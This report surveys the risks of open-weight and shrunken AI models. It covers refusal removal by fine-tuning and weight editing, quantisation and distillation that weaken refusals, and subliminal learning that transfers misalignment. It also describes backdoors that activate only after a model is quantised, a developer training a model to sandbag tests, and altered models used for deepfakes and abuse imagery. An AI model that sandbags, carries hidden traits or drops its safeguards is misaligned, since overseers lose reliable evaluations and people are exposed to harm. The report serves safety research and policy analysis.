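| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |
| *Disinformation campaign* | *10,000–600,000* |

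Puri's figures do not support his claim that every ordinary workload needs more computing than any of the campaigns. The call centre and the e-mail screening need much less than the disinformation campaign, the figures for the driving and protein workloads overlap with the campaign's, and only the advertising system clearly needs more.

The e-mail figure is probably too low. Puri assumes 1,000 employees who each receive 100 e-mails of 100 tokens, which makes 10 million tokens, but he gives the total as 800,000. With 10 million tokens, the screening would take about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest version of the campaign.

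A weaker form of the argument still holds, because harmful and legitimate uses overlap enough in the computing power they need to make a threshold impractical. A limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a biologist from predicting protein structures. And since the campaign could run on an Apple desktop, regulators would have to restrict computers that people already have at home.

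Puri considers the objection that limits on computing would at least keep harmful campaigns small. He accepts this for threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, but argues that a small campaign can still do great damage. His example is the Brexit accounts, whose 65,000 tweets a single chip could easily generate. He says the accounts are thought to have influenced the vote but doesn't estimate how many votes they changed, which weakens the example.

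A training threshold can also affect small models indirectly. Developers often make a small model more capable by distilling a larger one, so rules for the larger model could limit the capabilities passed to the smaller one. These rules would not help when the larger model is open and below the threshold, which Epoch's estimates suggest is common.

Puri would rather have regulators test what models can do, including how well they persuade and deceive. He concedes that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The tests would also have to cover altered copies.

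### How dangerous ability grows with size

The speed at which capability moves onto personal computers matters mainly if large models are more dangerous than small ones once their refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, one of the groups behind TamperBench, tested whether they are. It compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards, and found similar patterns in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

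They removed refusals in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other involved no training and edited the weights directly to suppress the model's internal signal for refusing. They then measured two things separately:

- **Compliance** is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model answers. For biology, the test had 283 such requests.
- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge that is related to weapons and attacks. The researchers looked only at which of the four options the model thought most likely, so a tendency to refuse could not lower the score.

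They multiplied the two to estimate the model's effective dangerous capability:

$$E = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

The safety gap is $E$ after the safeguards are removed minus $E$ before. In biology, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of requests, so $E$ stayed below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the original model was more compliant. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent and hardly changed accuracy.

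Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. If both complied 95 per cent of the time, $E$ would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would see almost no difference between the two.

The product flatters weak models. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets 25 per cent right, so it would score about 0.24 if it complied just as often. A simple correction for guessing is

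$$\text{share known} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

which gives 40 per cent for the smallest model and 80 per cent for the largest. On this measure, a model with about 400 times as many parameters knows only twice as much. Size clearly adds dangerous knowledge, but slowly, and a better-trained small model might make up a good part of the difference.

Small models also suffered more from crude alteration. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the loss shrank as the models got larger. Editing the weights directly caused no noticeable loss at any size tested, so an attacker could avoid this cost. (The researchers did not have the hardware to edit the 405-billion-parameter model in this way.)

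Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, as the trial with novices in Boston showed. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two families of models, both now old, and they warn that $E$ may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on related subjects.

Their results show that, among models of the same generation, larger ones are more dangerous without safeguards. Puri found that smaller models in each new generation reach scores that once required larger ones. If hazardous knowledge follows the same path as general test scores, next year's small models will be about as dangerous as today's larger ones. This is a guess, because Puri's tests did not cover hazardous knowledge, although web access can make up for some of the knowledge a small model lacks.

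### How far small and open models lag

Another measure of the trend is how long a level of ability takes to reach ordinary hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It based the estimate on four measures, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

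| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% | 25% |
| Phi 3 Medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 33% | 54% |
| o1-mini (closed) | September 2024 | Not public | 60% | 74% |
| o1 (closed) | December 2024 | Not public | 75% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, updated version | July 2025 | 31 billion | 71% | 81% |
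| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 billion | 62% | 74% |

About eight months after OpenAI released o1-mini, the 8-billion-parameter model matched it on both tests. The open model's weights take up about 4 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

More recent data suggest that the lag has not disappeared. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, based on a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9. The base model is slightly too large to count as small here, but at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 17.5 gigabytes and would fit on the same gaming chip. Claude Opus 4.1, a large closed model, had scored 144.7 six months earlier. But OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so Qwen was at least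 ten months behind the best closed models. The scores have a margin of error of several points either way.

Open models too large for a home computer follow more closely. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap on the index grew from about 7 points to 8. These changes are too small to show that open models are falling further behind, but they also don't suggest that the gap is about to close.

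For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with a newer closed model until step 11 of 32, then stalled.

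Refusals hardly affected AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

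The narrowing may already have stopped. AISI had noted that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it had measured, and that open models might not repeat them. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests, though The Decoder reports that it still did better than GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their two estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

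Open models can be harmful even with a lag of several months. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a gaming chip. In the talk that AI Engineer summarised, Ahmad Osman forecasts that an equally capable model will run on a single gaming chip, the RTX 5090, by late 2027. He calls this conservative, and Epoch's estimate for consumer hardware implies an earlier date. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 to February 2026 on AISI's tests, so a 12-month lag would bring the same ability to a gaming chip by early 2027. However, Epoch's estimate is based on general tests, and it may take longer for small models to be able to carry out long attacks.

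## Quantised and distilled models: what shrinking does to safety training

Developers usually test a model at full precision, but most people who run one on a laptop or phone use a shrunken copy. Quantisation makes such a copy by rounding the weights of a finished model, while distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that third parties often make these copies and usually check only whether they are still capable. Rounding to 8 bits seems to leave refusal rates roughly unchanged, but rounding to 4 bits can lower them, raise them or have no effect, depending on the method and the model. Distillation can produce a model with much of its teacher's skill and far fewer refusals than an ordinary chat model.

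### Rounding to sixteen values

Four bits can represent 16 different values. A common method divides the weights into groups of 64 and spaces the 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If those two weights are −0.30 and 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.003 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.138.

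Each error is tiny, but a model has billions of weights, and together the errors shift the score it gives to every possible next token. Suppose only two openings compete, one that refuses and one that complies. The probability of refusing is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the refusal's lead in score. If rounding lowers $d$ by 0.2, a request with a lead of 5 hardly changes, from 99.3 to 99.2 per cent. A request with a lead of 0.1 goes from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, and a model that always picks the likeliest token now complies.

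A correct answer to an ordinary question can begin in many ways, so a different first word rarely spoils it. When a request is harmful, the first few tokens largely decide whether the model helps, as the Llama 2 experiments showed. Tests of ordinary answers can therefore miss a change in refusals. That change may not be for the worse, since rounding can just as well increase the refusal's lead as reduce it.

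Individual answers are a poor guide to how quantisation affects safety training. When Kaya rounded three small models to 8 bits, the verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3 to 10 per cent of harmful requests. Refusals became compliance about as often as the reverse, so the overall compliance rates stayed about the same.

### Refusals before and after quantisation

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several quantisation methods on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and concluded that every method made the models less safe. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered.

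| Method | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (no fine-tuning, more random word choice) | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| AQLM (with fine-tuning on harmless data) | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT (with fine-tuning on harmless data) | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA (with adapter training on harmless data) | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Only the AWQ row isolates the effect of rounding, and that test was unusual because the model was set to choose its words more randomly. That setting alone had raised the original model's rate from 0.3 to 29.8 per cent. The other three methods combine rounding with fine-tuning, here on ten harmless examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken Llama 2's refusals without any rounding, so the fine-tuning may account for much of the increase. Going from 8 bits to 4 added less than 2 percentage points in each of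 these three rows. With ten openly harmful examples instead, the rates were between 65 and 85 per cent, which also seems to be due to the training data.

A wider comparison, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), shows the differences between the methods more clearly. It tested 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. GGUF is a file format that many people use to run models at home.

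| Format | Largest change in refusal rate for any model, as scored by an AI judge (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 |

The results in the 4-bit rows differ by a factor of about 20, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict them well. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved, so someone who checked only quality would have approved them. However, the quality scores mostly measured how closely an answer resembled a reference text, which is a loose test of ability. Software, rather than people, also decided which answers counted as refusals.

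Kaya found that quantisation can raise or lower a model's compliance with harmful requests. When the test supplied the opening of a compliant answer, a 4-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, compared with 18.0 per cent at full precision. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 34.8 per cent of a set of trick prompts after quantisation, down from 45.0 per cent. But it also refused more harmless requests worded in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no significant change on either test.

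To find out why, Kaya gave the Qwen2.5 and Llama models artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors but in a different pattern. Across six such versions of each model, compliance rose or fell by several points, and the changes averaged close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real errors, the estimated effect also reversed. The pattern of rounding therefore determines whether refusals increase or decrease, and nothing Kaya measured could predict which would happen. With errors half the size of the real ones, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, but its compliance dropped by 5.8 points.

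This helps explain why results differ between studies. In Kadadekar's comparison, AWQ lowered the refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of a model with the same name and size was no more compliant than the original. The two studies used different prompts and probably different roundings. Their results were similar for the most popular 4-bit GGUF variant, which changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's study and not significantly in Kaya's. This is fairly reassuring for people who run models at home, but it covers only small models, and an unlucky rounding is still possible.

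Attackers can also exploit quantisation. Kaya cites work by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave badly only after somebody quantises them, so testing the full-precision version would not reveal the problem.

Accidental changes of a few points hardly matter to someone who wants a model without refusals, because harmful fine-tuning removes them far more reliably. The changes mostly affect ordinary users, who may assume that the developer's safety results apply to the copy on their own machine. Chen and colleagues propose a repair that uses the original model's answers to retrain only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that it restored the quantised models' safety with little loss of ability.

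### How a student gains skill without refusals

The simplest kind of distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its text contains only the word it picked, but the student can learn from all three probabilities. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how much they differ, which Qi and colleagues used to compare safety-trained models with base models. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a developer shrinking its own model or somebody distilling an open one.

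Either way, the student learns from how the teacher responds to the prompts in the training set. If those are all mathematics and programming problems, the teacher has nothing to refuse, and the loss doesn't reward refusal. A student that starts as a base model will then probably never learn to refuse, and one that starts as a chat model can become less likely to refuse than it was before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this in several model families, where distillation on harmless tasks made the students more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

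Some of a teacher model's safeguards may be outside the model itself, so a student trained on its answers will not have them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported unsafe answer rates of around 10 per cent with an external risk-control system and over 20 per cent without it. Open models can also gain hazardous abilities from training on answers that a closed model is permitted to give.

### The small models distilled from DeepSeek R1

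In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and six models distilled from it. Four of the distilled models are small, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. R1's training included reinforcement learning for safety, but DeepSeek documented no such training for the distilled models.

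Two studies compared the distilled models with Instruct models, the ready-made chat versions from the same families. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the models responded safely to four sets of harmful prompts, and averaged their scores on five reasoning tests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the models refused risky questions in Chinese. Each cell gives the Instruct model's score followed by the distilled model's.

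| Model | Safe answers | Refusals in Chinese | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 81.6% → 35.8% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 16.1% → 44.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 80.7% → 45.4% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 44.9% → 60.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 85.0% → 55.7% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 27.4% → 56.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 86.5% → 64.5% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 44.4% → 70.2% |

The first and last columns clearly show that distillation can pass on skill without refusals. The smallest model nearly tripled its reasoning score, while its share of safe answers fell by more than half. The Chinese results are much milder. Many of those questions concern discrimination and political or social values rather than crime, and R1 itself refused only 67.6 per cent of risky questions in the same team's earlier *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Across all six distilled models, the share of harmful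 answers in Chinese rose slightly in two and fell in four.

For most of the small models, the table compares a student that never had much safety training with a relative that did, so the difference is not a loss caused by distillation. Zhang and colleagues describe all six starting models as Instruct versions, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* names ordinary base versions for the two students it covers, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) does the same for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students. Someone who downloads one of these students gets a model with weak refusals whatever the cause, but the developer has to add safety training rather than find a way to preserve it.

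The largest distilled model is a better test of whether distillation weakens safety training, because it started from a chat model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found it less safe than the original on all four tests. Its share of safe answers fell from 52.9 to 46.0 per cent on a broad set of harmful requests, and from 70.4 to 43.2 per cent when users tried to get it to run harmful code. Where both models gave unsafe answers, the distilled model's were more useful to a malicious user. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested prompts designed to get past refusals, and their success rate rose from 7.9 per cent before distillation to 58.6 per cent after. But distillation made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 32-billion-parameter base model more resistant to this kind of prompt.

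Teaching the distilled models to refuse unsafe requests took little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then answered safely 90.3 per cent of the time, and its reasoning score dropped only from 44.2 to 43.0 per cent. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports a similar improvement at 14 billion parameters, where full refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 24.5 to 87.0 per cent. DeepSeek could probably have released safer distilled models with little extra training, although anyone could then have removed the refusals.

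Some later distilled models behave differently. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked less private information than Instruct models but repeated more stereotypes. The distilled models also refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, while the Instruct models refused 0.5 per cent, so distillation can leave a model too cautious on some subjects.

### Subliminal learning

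A student model can fail to learn something because its training text did not contain it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits from its teacher that do not appear in the text, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the teacher's. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to *Defence against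 the dark arts of distillation* (2026), misalignment can spread in the same way, even after filtering has removed every visible trace of it. A developer could therefore read a whole dataset, find nothing wrong and still train a student that picks up the broad bad behaviour of a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code.

Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when teacher and student shared a starting model. A simplified version of their argument shows why that might matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta_T$ the weights of the teacher after it has acquired the trait. For small changes, a matrix $J$ converts a change in weights into a change in the outputs on the training prompts, so the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If a student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's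 outputs, its first step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \quad\text{and so}\quad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The product cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and this guarantee disappears. The argument covers one small step and does not say how much of the trait will come across.

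Later work found that teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting model, although sharing one made the effect much stronger when students learned from the teacher's text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small base models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been pretrained on their data in a different order, the share fell to 19 per cent, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared starting model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

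Tang and colleagues also found part of the hidden signal by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred. The random numbers kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. So the signal can be as simple as a slight preference for some numbers, which no filter that checks meaning would catch.

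It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice, or how readily dangerous traits would pass between large chat models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they changed all of a model's weights instead of training an adapter, and mostly disappeared when the standing instructions differed between training and testing. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the same instructions and in 12.9 per cent without them, close to its original 8.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues got transfer after changing all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. They tested harmless preferences, and some of their strongest results between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's language.

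### Established effects and effects of the method

How well a trait survives distillation depends on the type of trait as well as the method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those that learned from the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. Broader behaviour transferred even when students learned from lists of numbers. Ordinary refusals also depend on the prompt, so they may be among the traits that distillation transfers least well unless the training set includes harmful requests.

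There is strong evidence that a student model can gain skill without gaining refusals, and that traits can pass between closely related models through data that looks unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning. There is much less evidence, outside small experiments, that subliminal learning happens between unrelated models. There is also strong evidence that 4-bit rounding can change a model's refusals without spoiling its ordinary answers, though whether it does so in a given copy depends on the format and the exact rounding. Whether distillation weakens existing refusals depends on the starting model and the training data. A developer's safety results for the original are therefore only a rough guide to a shrunken copy, and whoever publishes the copy needs to test it again.

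## Altered models in circulation: image generators and chatbots changed for harmful use

People outside research labs have published tens of thousands of altered models that anyone can download. A count of models on a website shows that they are available, but not what anyone has done with them, and proof that somebody used one doesn't establish that the use hurt anyone. For image generators, there is evidence of availability, use and harm. For chatbots, there is a great deal of evidence that altered copies are available, a little that people use them for crime, and hardly any that a particular crime depended on the alteration.

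### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan was one of the first altered models to cause a public row. In May 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher announced that he would make a language model write like the users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist posts. He started with GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers. He fine-tuned it on millions of posts that other researchers had already collected from the board and published.

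GPT-J was a base model with no safety training, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning instead made it write in the style of the board, producing racist and sexist abuse along with jokes and conspiracy theories.

In June, Kilcher let a bot post the model's output on /pol/ unsupervised, without disclosing that it was a bot. Most people who replied did not know they were dealing with software, though some tried to expose it. He also published the model on Hugging Face, which restricted and then disabled access as criticism grew. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took the unusual step of joining the discussion himself, and more than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning the experiment.

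Kilcher's own publicity leaves no doubt that people could get this model and that somebody used it. Harm is harder to establish, because the board was full of abuse before the bot began posting and Kilcher had no comparison that could show whether its posts changed anyone's views or behaviour.

### Synthetic images of child sexual abuse

The evidence of harm is strongest for image generators, and the gravest harm involves children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, and its analysts have legal permission to view it. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026), 14 per cent more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

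The total grew slowly because a fall in still images partly offset a rise in videos from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 stills in 2025. Working back from the 14 per cent increase gives about 7,000 in 2024, so the number of stills fell by roughly a third. The fall did not last, as the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which relays a story from The Guardian, gives a figure for the first half of 2026 that is already well above the whole of 2025.

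| Period | AI still images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 (calculated) | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 (calculated) | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the figures |

These are counts of what analysts found and assessed, so they would rise if analysts searched harder or the public reported more, even if offenders made no more than before. That could explain some of the ups and downs in still images, but it could hardly explain the rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000.

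Realistic AI imagery still appears in only a small share of IWF's confirmed reports. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 such reports in 2025, up from 193. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, more than 600 times as many. However, analysts put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

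None of these totals separates images made with altered open-weight models from those made with ordinary apps. The clearest sign that altered models are involved comes from a forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. In December 2025, IWF's analysts found 202 models there, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. IWF also believes that adapters are driving the growth of this material. It has not measured this, but its analysts have some evidence because they sometimes find traces in an image of the model and adapter that produced it.

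A sexual image of a real child violates that child as soon as someone makes it, whereas a chatbot's instructions for making a poison hurt nobody until someone follows them. The same model can then produce more images. Some of these images are so realistic that the IWF's analysts can tell they are synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened.

Children are reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), from a British child-safeguarding board, gives figures from Report Remove, a service that IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports from children about suspected faked imagery of themselves, compared with 397 in all of 2025. By the end of June, it had acted on 268 reports of confirmed abuse material that involved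 suspected fakes. These figures are good evidence of harm but do little to show what caused it, because some of the fakes may come from commercial apps or ordinary photo editing.

### Deepfake models of adults

A deepfake is a synthetic image of an identifiable person that looks like a photograph. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the altered image generators on public websites that are built to make them. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four out of five of them adapters, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

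Downloads were spread across many models, with an average of about 430 each. The 100 most popular models accounted for less than a tenth of the total, so removing the models of the most famous people would leave most of the demand unaffected. The supply was more concentrated. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, the other half had shared 96 per cent of the models, and one user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning such users could slow the flow. Money does not seem to be the main motive, at least on the site itself, since tips for all these models came to about $1,500.

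The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image generators, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person.

| Base model | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
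| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96 per cent of the deepfake models depicted women. Most of the popular ones showed film stars, musicians and other public figures, but more than 1,000 of the celebrity models on Civitai had Instagram tags, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux caused the jump because it produced better images and was cheaper to customise. The timing fits, although uploads were already rising before August. If they are right, the release of one benign model made thousands of harmful ones more convincing, though its developer had no part in making them.

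The study is strong evidence that the models were available and in demand. It is weaker evidence of how much they were used, because one download can lead to no images or to thousands. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not confirm how well the models worked. They also could not establish how many people wanted the models for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent with more explicit terms, but they had a reason to avoid sexual tags because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people.

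In a survey cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. As with the reports from British children, nobody knows what share of these deepfakes came from altered open-weight models.

### What hosting sites remove

Most users get altered models from a few websites, so these sites are the obvious place to intervene. Hugging Face's policy, as quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake models on the site, which probably broke its rules, since none of the model pages they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's policy at the time covered the sample images on a model's page but not what the model could produce, so an uploader could stay within the rules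 by displaying only modest pictures.

Stricter enforcement is possible. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce them. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery.

Civitai later also banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about seven times as many on Civitai, so the ban may still have made these models harder to find.

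Transformer, a publication about AI policy, and 404 Media both investigated Hugging Face in 2025, and the company removed some of the tools they found. In November 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others were still there, including some aimed at senior American politicians. Most of the users from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. This looks much like the company's handling of GPT-4chan four years earlier, when it acted on a particular model after that model became controversial.

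Hugging Face also runs image tools on its own servers, where it has far more control than over downloaded files. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Of the nine most popular image-editing tools, seven undressed an AI-generated woman on request, and only 3 per cent of all the tools the group audited had any moderation of their output. These tools may be ordinary image editors that were never trained to refuse, rather than altered models. But Hugging Face could monitor them and switch them off, so open weights do not make the lack of safeguards unavoidable.

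AI Forensics also set up a decoy tool that collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests within a week. Of the total, 73 per cent were sexual, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. This is some of the best evidence of what people try to do when a tool is available, because nobody had advertised the decoy for adult content. However, the figures cover only one tool and count requests rather than people, so a few users could have made many of the requests.

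### Chatbots without refusals

There are fewer altered chatbots than celebrity image models, but their number has grown about tenfold. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The story, from the American broadcaster NPR, draws on research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. People made these copies by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, without training the models further. NCITE found that they outnumber copies that lost their safeguards in other ways, including fine-tuning.

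A count like this depends on how uploaders label their models. It can include copies that nobody has tested, and it may count one altered model several times if it appears in different quantised versions. Even 6,000 is a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face, which already held more than 1.2 million when Hawkins and colleagues studied it.

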